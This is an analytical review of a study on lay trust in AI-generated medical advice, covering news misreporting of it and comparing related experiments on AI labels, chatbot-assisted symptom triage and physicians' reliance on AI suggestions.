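The abstract's other problems are of emphasis, and the reports tended to add to them. Shekar and colleagues removed "if not more" from one sentence of the preprint's abstract, but in the published abstract they still describe participants' tendency to follow the low-accuracy advice and seek medical attention as "comparable with, if not stronger than" their reaction to doctors' answers. ZDNET quotes a similar passage from the paper, in which participants' evaluation of the low-accuracy answers is "comparable with, if not superior to" that of the doctors' answers.

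The phrase "if not" in the abstract can mean "and perhaps even" or "though not". Hedrih chose the first meaning and wrote that the reactions were "sometimes even stronger". Digital Health Insights wrote that participants said they would follow the AI's mistaken advice at rates "comparable to or higher than" doctors' recommendations. Both reports presented as a finding what the abstract only hinted at. The averages were slightly higher, but the study found no significant difference in following advice or seeking care.

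An unfinished comparison in the abstract led to another error. Shekar and colleagues write that participants rated the high-accuracy AI answers as "significantly more valid, trustworthy, and complete/satisfactory", but do not say than what. Hedrih added "than the other two types of responses". The high-accuracy answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' answers, but not significantly higher than the low-accuracy AI answers. This matters for the question of overtrust because Hedrih's version would mean that lay readers had reliably noticed which AI answers were better, something the study left uncertain.

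The description of the low-accuracy answers changed most in the news reports. ZDNET first described them, fairly, as answers that doctors had judged "wrong, or at least possibly inaccurate", but its summary dropped the qualification and called them wrong. Digital Health Insights went further, writing of "clear factual mistakes". The physicians had recorded no such category, and more than half of the low-accuracy answers that participants could see came from what the researchers had originally called the medium group. None of the three detailed reports mentions this group, although it is the best reason for caution about the phrase "even when it's wrong".

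Digital Health Insights also contradicted itself twice. Its article opens by stating that participants preferred AI even when it was incorrect, but then quotes the authors as saying that low-accuracy AI answers performed "very similarly" to doctors' answers, which is not a preference for AI. The article also states that participants did not know the source of the answers, but later reports how they reacted when told that an answer came from a doctor assisted by AI. The writer evidently treated the three experiments as one. The abstract makes this mistake easy, since it gives "a total of 300 participants" but does not describe separate experiments.

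The study's abstract mentions "potentially harmful" advice and "unnecessary medical attention", which already go beyond what the study measured. Digital Health Insights added unsafe treatments, delayed diagnoses, misuse of medication and harm from self-treatment to the possible consequences. Bad advice could lead to any of these, and such injuries do occur, but the study's participants only rated texts on a screen.

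### What the reports got right

Hedrih's article is the most careful of the three in some respects. It names the right journal and the model. It calls the experts "raters" and the nonexperts "participants", which keeps readers from thinking that doctors were among the 300. It also warns that doctors who volunteer on a forum may not be giving their best answers, which is the only real criticism of the study's design in this coverage.

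ZDNET was better on the results. It gave the success rates for guessing the source, all close to 50%, and reported that people were as confident when wrong as when right. It explained that the researchers had assigned the labels at random, so some participants believed a doctor had written an AI answer. It pointed out that the disappointing reaction to "a doctor assisted by AI" complicates the researchers' hope of combining doctors and AI.

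Digital Health Insights correctly reported that participants found the AI answers easier to understand. It attributed this to the smooth, authoritative and jargon-free style of LLMs. This explanation is reasonable, and GPT-3's answers did compare well with the doctors' replies, which contained abbreviations and misspellings, but the study did not test it. The explanation also makes the result seem to be about AI alone, when much of it is due to the doctors' hurried forum replies.

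### Why the study was news in January 2026

By January 2026, the paper had been in print for eight months and the preprint had been public for seventeen. Nothing happened to the paper that month that would explain the new attention, and neither the New York Post nor NewsBytes is known to have said why it covered the study then.

News outlets most likely reported the study in January 2026 because medical chatbots were already in the news. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, that month. Landrum and colleagues see the product as formalising many people's existing use of general-purpose chatbots for health advice. An editor looking for research on whether people should trust such advice would have found the MIT paper easily, and its title states a clear conclusion.

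New research on chatbots' mistakes may also have helped prompt the January articles. A study in The Lancet Digital Health that month found that popular chatbots often failed to recognise false health claims written in confident medical language. Live Science reported that one result was a recommendation to insert garlic cloves into the rectum. The MIT study complemented this research by showing that people accepted doubtful claims from a machine. A Nature Medicine study that found chatbots no better than an ordinary internet search came out in February, too late to have prompted the articles.

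The authors' standing with journalists may also have brought reporters back to the paper. MIT Media Lab lists an article in The Guardian in which Pataranutaporn warned that people may trust AI health content too easily when it carries no disclaimer. The list is undated, so it doesn't show whether such interviews led to the renewed coverage or resulted from it.

The January articles may also have had nothing to do with ChatGPT Health. Websites often pick up one another's older stories, and the claim had already been in two headlines. Both explanations could be true. An article in the Post that discussed the new product and the study together would suggest that the product prompted the coverage, while one that closely followed an earlier report would suggest that the Post had picked up an older story.

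The answers in the study came from a 2022 model that OpenAI had withdrawn two years before the news coverage. Because the coverage appeared in the same weeks as the launch of ChatGPT Health, readers could easily assume that the study had tested that product or something like it.

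## Other experiments that compared ratings of AI and human advice

Many other researchers have asked people to rate medical advice from AI and from humans, often with larger samples and newer models than the MIT team used. Some hid the source, others gave the same text different labels, and a few did both. Hardly any included AI answers that experts had rated as weak, so these experiments are much better evidence about people's preference for AI text than about whether they trust it too much.

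### Ratings with the source hidden

The MIT team set out to extend the 2023 experiment by Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, in which clinicians preferred ChatGPT's replies to physicians'. The clinicians read replies to 195 questions from AskDocs, a medical forum on Reddit, without knowing who had written each reply. According to the systematic review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, the clinicians found 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

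The blinded physicians in the MIT study showed no such preference for GPT-3's answers. A likely reason is that ChatGPT tends to write long, sympathetic replies, while GPT-3's answers averaged little more than 40 words.

Ayers and colleagues' result has held up well for empathy. The review covers six direct comparisons of AI and physician replies, and raters found the AI significantly more empathetic in five of them. Pooling four studies gives a difference of 1.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60). At the central estimate, a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated more empathetic than a randomly chosen physician reply about 76% of the time. The equivalent figure for trust in the MIT study was 61%.

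The pooled figure is less certain than it looks. It comes from 2,604 evaluations, but several people often judged the same reply, so there were far fewer independent comparisons. The studies' results also varied more than chance would explain. A sympathetic reply can still be wrong, and only two of the ten studies in the review measured trust.

Experiments in which laypeople and experts rate the same answers come closer to testing whether people trust AI too much. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* (2026) describes one by Kim and colleagues about sleep problems. Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers more helpful and more empathetic than those of sleep specialists. Professionals also found ChatGPT's answers more empathetic, but they found the specialists' answers more helpful.

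*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (2025), by Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, describes a similar split in rheumatology. Seventeen patients rated a chatbot's answers about as highly as physicians' answers for comprehensiveness, readability and overall preference, while four rheumatologists rated the chatbot's answers lower on all three. Both results fit the MIT researchers' argument that experts see shortcomings lay readers miss, although four rheumatologists is a very small sample.

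The human author's expertise also affects ratings. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* also cites work by Singhal and colleagues, in which raters preferred AI answers to those of a generalist physician but not to those of specialists.

Clinicians do not reliably prefer answers from their own profession when they can't see who wrote them. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025), licensed mental health clinicians gave AI and expert psychological advice similar ratings for scientific quality and empathy. In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions* (2026), 52 physicians, about half of them working in North America, compared answers by LLMs, including GPT-4, with human answers and generally preferred the LLMs'. More than half of the physicians had less than five years of clinical experience, so the result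 may not hold for senior doctors.

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared answers about drug treatment from physicians and ChatGPT, and the physicians' answers were rated higher. The evaluators recognised nearly every chatbot answer, so they may have rated those answers lower partly because they came from AI.

Some researchers disguise AI text so that raters won't recognize it. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (2024) tested ChatGPT-4 on 100 questions from a German patient forum. The researchers told it to write as if it were a physician and deleted phrases such as "I am not a physician". This helps raters judge the text without knowing that AI wrote it, but it also removes a warning that a real user would see, so the ratings may overstate how much people trust a chatbot in practice.

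Newer models also compare well with forum doctors. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026), assessors used a ten-part checklist to judge replies to health questions on Reddit. More than 90% of ratings were favourable on nine of the ten parts for Gemini 2.5 Pro and on seven for GPT-5. For replies by users tagged as physicians, at least 45% of ratings were unfavourable on nine parts. GPT-5, though newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, did significantly worse on empathy and on giving references.

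A study covered in Healio's *Reassuring findings show that patients are open to AI-drafted messages* (2025) used more realistic material than forum replies. Doctors from several fields and a version of ChatGPT each answered three messages like those patients send through a clinic's website: a request to refill a prescription, a question about a side effect, and a question about a scan that showed possible cancer. Participants rated their satisfaction, the usefulness of the reply and how cared for they felt.

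The patients were open to AI drafts, as Healio's headline indicates, but the doctors had checked every AI message for accuracy before anyone rated it. The result therefore supports using AI drafts that a doctor has reviewed, but does not show how patients would react to a mistake the doctor missed.

### The closest experiment to a replication

Nobody is known to have repeated the MIT experiment with a newer model. Ruben and colleagues came closest. They had lay participants rate ChatGPT's and the physicians' replies to 65 of the questions Ayers and colleagues had used. Each of the 1,454 US adults read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply from 1 to 5. The researchers varied both who had written the reply and who participants were told had written it, so some participants read a ChatGPT reply labeled as a physician's and others the reverse.

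The average trust ratings were as follows:

| Real author | Told "physician" | Told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.94 | 3.58 |
| Physician | 3.12 | 2.76 |

ChatGPT's text scored 0.82 points higher than the physicians' text under either label, and the chatbot label lowered scores by 0.36 points whether ChatGPT or a physician had written the reply. Ratings for quality, empathy and overall liking followed the same pattern. As in the MIT study, participants most trusted AI text they believed a physician had written.

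Ruben and colleagues' experiment contradicts the MIT study on correctly labelled answers. Participants in the MIT study trusted the high-accuracy AI answers and the doctors' answers about equally, but Ruben and colleagues' participants trusted ChatGPT's replies more than the human ones, by 3.58 to 3.12, even when they knew a chatbot had written them. The AI label lowered trust by about the same amount in both experiments, but the text itself had twice as large an effect on trust in Ruben and colleagues' experiment.

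The physicians' replies on Reddit probably explain much of that difference. Eleven research assistants, who did not know that AI was involved, scored features of all the replies from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). The physicians' replies averaged 2.42 for seeming rushed, and ChatGPT's averaged 1.11. ChatGPT also did more to acknowledge the patient's feelings, respond to personal details and encourage follow-up. The two used medical jargon equally often, so plainer vocabulary does not explain ChatGPT's advantage.

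Ruben and colleagues warn that physicians may write very differently to their own patients. The MIT study has the same weakness, so the two experiments' agreement about AI text is weaker evidence than it first appears.

The published effect sizes are easy to misread. For trust, the real author accounts for 55% of the variation left after setting aside the label's effect. The test has only 59 degrees of freedom, which reflects the number of separate observations, so the researchers must have analysed averages for about 60 questions rather than the 1,454 individual ratings. Averaging removes most of the disagreement between people and makes any remaining difference look larger. The differences in rating points are a better guide to how much the text mattered to a reader.

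The researchers recruited 2,484 people and kept those who passed an attention check, summarised the question correctly and remembered which author they had been told about. The final sample included 978 people who had seen the "physician" label and only 476 who had seen the "chatbot" label. If the two groups started out equal, about 79% of the physician group and 38% of the chatbot group remained. The checks would then have excluded participants who overlooked or disbelieved the chatbot label, and the label's measured negative effect would apply only to people who noticed it. Unequal assignment from the start could also explain the numbers.

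Neither possibility casts much doubt on the preference for ChatGPT's text, because similar numbers of participants read ChatGPT's replies and physicians' replies under each label. But the experiment cannot test the claim in the MIT paper's title, because Ruben and colleagues did not assess whether the replies were correct. They recommend that future studies do so.

### What an AI label costs

Researchers can isolate the effect of a label by keeping the text the same and changing only the stated author. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) did this in two experiments with 2,280 people in total, reported in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*. Participants read four short exchanges, about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, a fear of public places and acid reflux. ChatGPT 3.5 had drafted the answers, and a physician had edited them and checked them for accuracy.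 The researchers told participants that the author was a human physician, an AI, or a physician working with AI.

In the first experiment, with 350 people per label, participants rated the answers as less reliable if they thought an AI had written them (by 0.28 standard deviations) or had helped a physician write them (by 0.29). They also rated these answers as less empathetic, by nearly the same amounts. In the second experiment, with a representative sample of 1,230 people in the UK, participants were also less willing to follow advice with either AI label, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. The label did not affect how easy they found the answers to understand.

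Reis and colleagues' experiments repeated the MIT findings on source labels with more than ten times as many people per label. These include the most surprising finding, that advice labelled "doctor assisted by AI" was rated no higher than advice labelled "AI". Participants marked down the "doctor assisted by AI" label even though it was the only true one in these experiments, whereas it was always false in the MIT study. The MIT finding is therefore unlikely to be just a product of small groups.

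Believing that an AI wrote an answer lowered its rating by a modest 0.3 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, someone who believes a physician wrote an answer will rate it higher than someone who believes an AI wrote it about 58% of the time. Reis and colleagues also offered participants a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. About 19% saved it when they thought the service was human, 19% when they thought it was an AI and 23% when they thought it combined the two. These differences were not significant, so people who rate AI advice a little lower may be just as curious to try it.

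Landrum and colleagues found that attributing advice to AI still reduced its credibility in July 2025, when they collected their data. Participants rated advice labeled as coming from ChatGPT or an "AI nurse" roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations less credible than advice labeled as coming from a human nurse, judging by the published standard errors. They were also slightly less convinced that the patient should take the AI's advice, at 3.22 for ChatGPT and 3.20 for the AI nurse on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 3.36 for the human nurse.

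The researchers presented the AI nurse as a system trained on medical data and ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool, but participants found them equally credible.

Advice that went against common expectations lost more credibility when the stakes were higher, with a drop of 0.20 points for advice about diet and 0.48 for advice about chest pain. In the chest-pain scenario, the expected advice was to get emergency care, and the unexpected advice was to treat acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. The researchers considered the unexpected advice accurate, but readers had good reason to be wary of it, because wrongly ruling out a heart attack is much worse than an unnecessary trip to hospital.

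Like the preference for familiar treatments in Raghunath and colleagues' study in Bangalore, the result suggests that lay readers may accept a mistake because it sounds right, whether it comes from a chatbot or a nurse. But the experiment did not include incorrect advice. Landrum told Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*, that its biggest limitation was not testing whether people can tell right AI advice from wrong.

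Landrum and colleagues also found that people who were more sceptical of conventional medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent. The correlation was only 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in competence ratings, and they found none for ChatGPT. Landrum told Dolan that this part of the work was very exploratory, so it is too early to conclude that AI nurses could reach people who avoid doctors.

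The AI label may lower ratings less as people get used to AI. The researchers quoted in HealthExec's *To tell or not to tell* expect that patients could become accustomed to AI-written replies. They also argue that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from, and that this matters more than the highest satisfaction score. The evidence for growing acceptance is weak so far. In Landrum and colleagues' study, people with more experience of AI rated the AI sources as more competent, but they also rated the human nurse as more competent.

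Disclaimers, another way to tell readers about the source, seem unreliable. Participants in the study by Denecke and Gabarron knew that all the advice came from a chatbot, and some replies carried a warning, such as a recommendation to consult a healthcare provider. The warnings had mixed effects on whether participants would seek a second opinion. Whether the tone was confident or tentative made little difference to their reactions. But the researchers did not vary tone, warnings and accuracy independently, and everyone read the replies in the same order, so the study is weak evidence about the effect of any one of these features.

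Denecke and Gabarron's results qualify the MIT finding, because their participants trusted inaccurate advice much less than accurate advice. However, when shown an inaccurate reply about chest pain, only 42% disagreed that it was accurate, while 27% agreed and 31% were neutral. Participants who rated their own health literacy highly were no more or less trusting than the others.

### Doctors who use AI and systems with a doctor present

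In their later experiment with advertisements for a fictitious doctor, Reis and colleagues also asked the 1,276 participants how willing they would be to make an appointment. Willingness averaged 3.61 when the advertisement did not mention AI, 3.32 when it said the doctor used AI for administration, and about 3.15 when it said the doctor used AI for diagnosis or treatment. Willingness fell more than ratings of trustworthiness, which dropped from 3.88 to between 3.61 and 3.66. This may be because people with a choice of doctors can respond to even a small doubt by picking someone else.

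According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians using AI face peer skepticism*, 276 clinicians at a large hospital system judged physicians who relied mainly on AI to be less competent. They gave better ratings to physicians who used it only to verify a decision, and the best ratings to those who did not use it at all.

An experiment by the University of Michigan and Michigan State University seems to support the opposite conclusion. Wadley reports in *The algorithm will see you now?* that 3,000 US adults chose between pairs of imaginary medical visits in December 2024. Each person evaluated 12 visits, for a total of 36,000 observations. The visits differed in six features, including how well the AI performed, whether a clinician was present and who had approved the system. According to NEJM Clinician, the imagined complaint was a rash that an AI system had diagnosed.

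The researchers varied the features separately, so they could work out how much each one changed people's choices. AI that performed at or above the level of specialists made people up to 32.5% more likely to choose a visit. A clinician's presence made them 18.4% more likely.

These results suggest that a doctor's involvement can make AI more attractive, which neither the MIT researchers nor Reis and colleagues found when they used a combined label. As with the Dutch skin cancer app, the likely reason is that participants could compare versions with and without a doctor. The results don't contradict the finding that an AI label lowers ratings, because nobody could choose a doctor working without AI.

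Participants in the Michigan study cared more about accuracy than about anything else once they were told how accurate the AI was. The MIT participants had to judge accuracy from the text, and their ratings hardly followed it. Lay readers may therefore care about errors but trust weak advice because they can't recognise it. If so, publishing test results for a medical AI could help them more than labelling its answers as AI-generated.

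An AI's opinion can also change how much people trust a doctor. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment led by Penn State researchers. They gave 135 US adults a short online therapy session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot that played a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

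Participants found the recommendation more credible when CareBot agreed. When it disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier. Both effects appeared only among participants who found Dr. Alex human-like, and the increase in uncertainty was greatest among those who believed that machines are more accurate and objective than people.

The experiment suggests that people do not simply discount AI, since CareBot's disagreement counted against the doctor. But the study measured the effect of agreement, not whether people trusted the AI more than the doctor, and disagreement from a second human doctor might have counted just as much. The recommendation was low-risk, and the sample was small for detecting effects that depend on participants' beliefs about machines.

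### Physicians who knew the source

Shekar and colleagues blamed bias against AI for the lower grades that physicians gave GPT-3's answers when they knew the source. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study of internal medicine faculty that points to a different conclusion. The physicians rated AI-generated advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They adopted its recommendations at nearly identical rates, whatever they believed the source to be.

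Random assignment makes the faculty study a better test of bias than the MIT comparison, but the two tasks differed in ways that could affect the result. Physicians who ask for a consultation want help with a decision and may judge advice by its usefulness, while graders check a text for mistakes. The faculty study therefore weakens the claim that doctors generally mark down AI, but it does not show that the MIT graders were unbiased.

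The mental health clinicians in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* guessed who wrote the advice about as accurately as chance would predict, but gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. Their ratings seem to support the claim of bias. The belief may have raised the ratings, or clinicians who liked a piece of advice may have concluded that an expert wrote it. The study can't separate these explanations because the beliefs were not randomly assigned.

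### How the text and the label combine

Three experiments varied both the author and the label, so their results can be compared directly. Each used a trust scale from 1 to 5:

| Experiment | Lead of AI text over human text | Cost of the AI label | AI's lead when labels are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT study, high-accuracy AI answers | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Ruben and colleagues | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
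| Sun and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.22 | −0.14 |

The last column is the AI text's lead minus the points lost to the label. Under honest labels, AI advice is rated higher only if its text leads by more than the label takes away, which was between about 0.2 and 0.45 points in these experiments. In Landrum and colleagues' experiment, AI labels lowered ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points, which is within the same range, although that experiment measured credibility and compared AI with a nurse.

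The AI text's lead over human text varied far more, from almost nothing to 0.82 points. It was largest against hurried Reddit replies and smallest against reference material by health professionals. Lay readers who did not know the source usually preferred the AI text or rated it about equal to the human text, including in comparisons involving sleep problems, rheumatology questions, urology messages and hospital discharge letters. How much they preferred it seems to depend on how much care the human author took.

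The MIT result for high-accuracy answers is fairly typical in its direction, but it is a poor basis for claiming that people generally trust AI more than doctors. When participants are correctly told which advice came from AI, whether they trust AI more depends on which human replies it is compared with. Other experiments provide much less support for the finding on low-accuracy answers, because most researchers either checked the AI's advice before showing it to anyone or did not assess its accuracy.

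## Experiments that measured decisions

A trust rating measures a reader's impression of an answer, but the reader may still ignore the answer, check it elsewhere or ask a doctor. Shekar and colleagues measured only participants' intentions to follow the advice. According to *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, other experiments on whether people follow a chatbot's medical advice also relied largely on intentions rather than observed behaviour.

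In a decision experiment, participants make a choice, such as picking a diagnosis or deciding whether to call an ambulance, and the researchers determine beforehand which choices are right. A comparison group without AI shows whether the advice helped. These experiments can detect overreliance (acting on wrong advice) and underreliance (failing to use right advice). Participants may also have to describe the problem to the AI themselves, whereas rating studies give them finished answers. Because most of the patients are invented, the results don't show how the advice affects health.

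### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, February 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a medical problem. The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific between August and October 2024 and made each group resemble the national population.

Each participant worked through up to two of ten invented scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The scenarios included irrelevant details about lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out which details mattered. They chose one of five next steps, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions on which they based their choice.

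Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best next step for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering. A participant's answer about conditions counted as correct if it named at least one from the doctors' combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, which could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually that of the National Health Service. The researchers collected 600 responses per group. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, with no participant in between:

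| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the best next step, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best next step in 56.3%. Participants who used them named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best next step in fewer than 44.2%.

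The control group was significantly better than the chatbot users at naming relevant conditions. Their odds of naming one (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that the control group succeeded a little under half the time. They were also more likely to name the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags. The paper's abstract and The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprinted New York Times article, both describe the chatbot users as "no better" than the control group, which understates how much worse they were at naming conditions.

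The four groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right next step. Overall, 43% of choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. With 600 responses per group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is almost six percentage points, so the researchers could have missed a small benefit or harm from using a chatbot.

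In a summary on their institute's website, Bean and colleagues write that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. The result for conditions supports this, but the result for next steps, which determine whether a patient gets care in time, does not. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to search or to rely on their own judgment, so the experiment cannot show which of the two is better.

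GPT-4o did not improve the participants' decisions, but after the task, those who had used it were more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes. Measuring only opinions would therefore have made GPT-4o seem helpful.

### Where the conversations went wrong

In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, about 26 percentage points less often than when they had the full scenario. The rate fell by at least another 34 points in participants' final answers.

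Incomplete descriptions explain much of the loss within the conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely and found that 16 participants had given only part of the necessary information in their first message. Seven of the 16 mentioned further symptoms later. In one conversation about gallstones, the participant reported severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion. Patients leave out the same kinds of details with doctors, but doctors are trained to ask for them.

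Some participants narrowed the conversation by asking yes-or-no questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer at first, then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details. Another advised a participant in the UK to call a partial US phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

The larger loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models' responses contained an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34.0% of which were on the doctors' list. Participants' final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, 38.7% of which were on the list, so participants did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

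Small changes in wording could also make a big difference to the advice, according to Bean, who is quoted in the Star. Two participants given the same scenario, the bleed around the brain, each told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one to rest in a dark room and take a painkiller, and the other to go to the emergency room.

This example is less arbitrary than it sounds, because only the participant who got the right advice had written that the headache came on suddenly and was the worst ever, details that point to a bleed. The reassuring reply was still a serious mistake, because the symptoms in the less detailed message were enough to raise suspicion of meningitis, which GPT-4o named as another possible cause when it gave the correct advice.

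Mahdi, the senior author, told Science News that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it" (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*). That describes the results for conditions well, but it fits the next steps less well, since the models working alone got 44% of those wrong.

Testing with simulated patients would have missed much of the problem. When the researchers replaced the participants with an LLM playing the patient, the LLM named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. It also didn't do poorly on the same scenarios as they did.

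### Whether newer chatbots would help more

An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company had phased out the model used in the study and that the models behind ChatGPT were now significantly better at health questions. The spokesperson cited internal data showing fewer invented facts and fewer errors in potentially urgent situations. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether users would benefit.

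OpenAI's reply is strongest on next steps, where the tested models had much room to improve. Greater medical knowledge could hardly have helped with identifying conditions, since the models already named a relevant one almost every time when given the whole scenario. A change in how chatbots hold a conversation could matter more. According to OpenAI's figures in The Star, current ChatGPT models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question than the earlier version.

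In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version let users decide what to mention. The other four drew out more information, using either the standard questions doctors learn to ask or questions the model chose. On average, these four were 27.6% more accurate than the first.

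The interviewing versions included the right diagnosis among their top five in 72% to 78% of cases, judged against what users said a clinician had told them. This is good evidence that a chatbot can make up for incomplete descriptions. But the researchers did not measure which diagnosis users believed or what they did next. Bean and colleagues' participants lost the most accuracy when choosing among suggestions.

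Some evidence suggests that software can improve what patients do. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of an AI platform on which patients assess their own symptoms. After using it, patients were less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. Unusually for this field, the researchers examined the care patients received as well as their intentions. The result does not contradict Bean and colleagues', because a dedicated symptom checker may guide its users more firmly than a general chatbot.

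### Physicians who followed a wrong classification

Medical training does not reliably protect people from wrong AI advice. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, July 2026) reports two experiments with 223 people on Prolific who said they worked as doctors. The participants imagined treating an invented disease with a drug still under development. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, participants decided whether to give the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

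The classification was meaningless. In one experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever the AI's label. In the other, the drug was useless, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating is the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it:

| Drug | AI's label for the patient | Patients given the drug | Average effectiveness rating | Correct rating |
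|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective (105 physicians) | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective (105 physicians) | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless (118 physicians) | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless (118 physicians) | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians gave the drug more often to patients with the "high sensitivity" label and thought it worked better for them. With a real drug, such a mistake would deprive patients of a treatment that could help them.

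The physicians who used the effective drug have a partial excuse. The average participant treated about 27 patients labelled as highly sensitive and 17 labelled as less sensitive, so few that a physician could easily miss a true difference of 20 percentage points in recovery. Vinas and colleagues think participants probably assumed that someone had already tested the AI, and a physician who assumed this could reasonably keep believing in some difference.

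The physicians credited the ineffective drug with a considerable effect, even though the average physician left about 19 patients with the "low sensitivity" label untreated and about 13 of them recovered anyway. The physicians treated most of the patients labelled as highly sensitive, so they saw many recoveries after treatment and had few untreated patients in that group for comparison.

The experiments cannot show how much of this was due to AI, because no group worked without a classification or received one from a human expert. In 2025, the same researchers had found the same pattern among members of the public without attributing the classification to an AI, so "overtrust in labels" may be a better description. The task was also artificial, since real doctors know a patient's history and can consult other evidence.

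In the experiment with the effective drug, the physicians also rated how reliable they found the AI and answered a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI in general. Neither measure predicted how often they gave the drug or how closely they followed the labels. A group of 105 physicians is too small to rule out a weak connection, but the result is another reason not to infer decisions from stated trust.

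### Doctors and medical students with an LLM

Trials with clinicians have had mixed results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without an LLM. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the LLM and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. As in Bean and colleagues' experiment, people gained little from access to a capable model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks.

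Medical students gained far more from using an LLM in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a 2026 trial with 68 participants. Students with an LLM put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with an LLM got the diagnosis right and none of the others did.

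A lack of expertise cannot fully explain that gain, because Bean and colleagues' participants knew even less medicine and gained nothing. Students can probably recognise which findings matter and tell the model about them, and they know enough to judge whether a suggested disease fits. They also had more to learn from the model than experienced physicians would. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), an LLM's suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists, which fits this explanation.

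The same physicians gained much less when the LLM's output was biased. Wrong advice can be especially harmful when physicians are inexperienced, as an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues illustrates. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to establish the system's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

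| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures combine the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so they do not show how the radiologists would have done alone. But even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers also made the suggestions wrong unusually often. A doctor using a more accurate system would see fewer wrong suggestions, but might be less suspicious of them.

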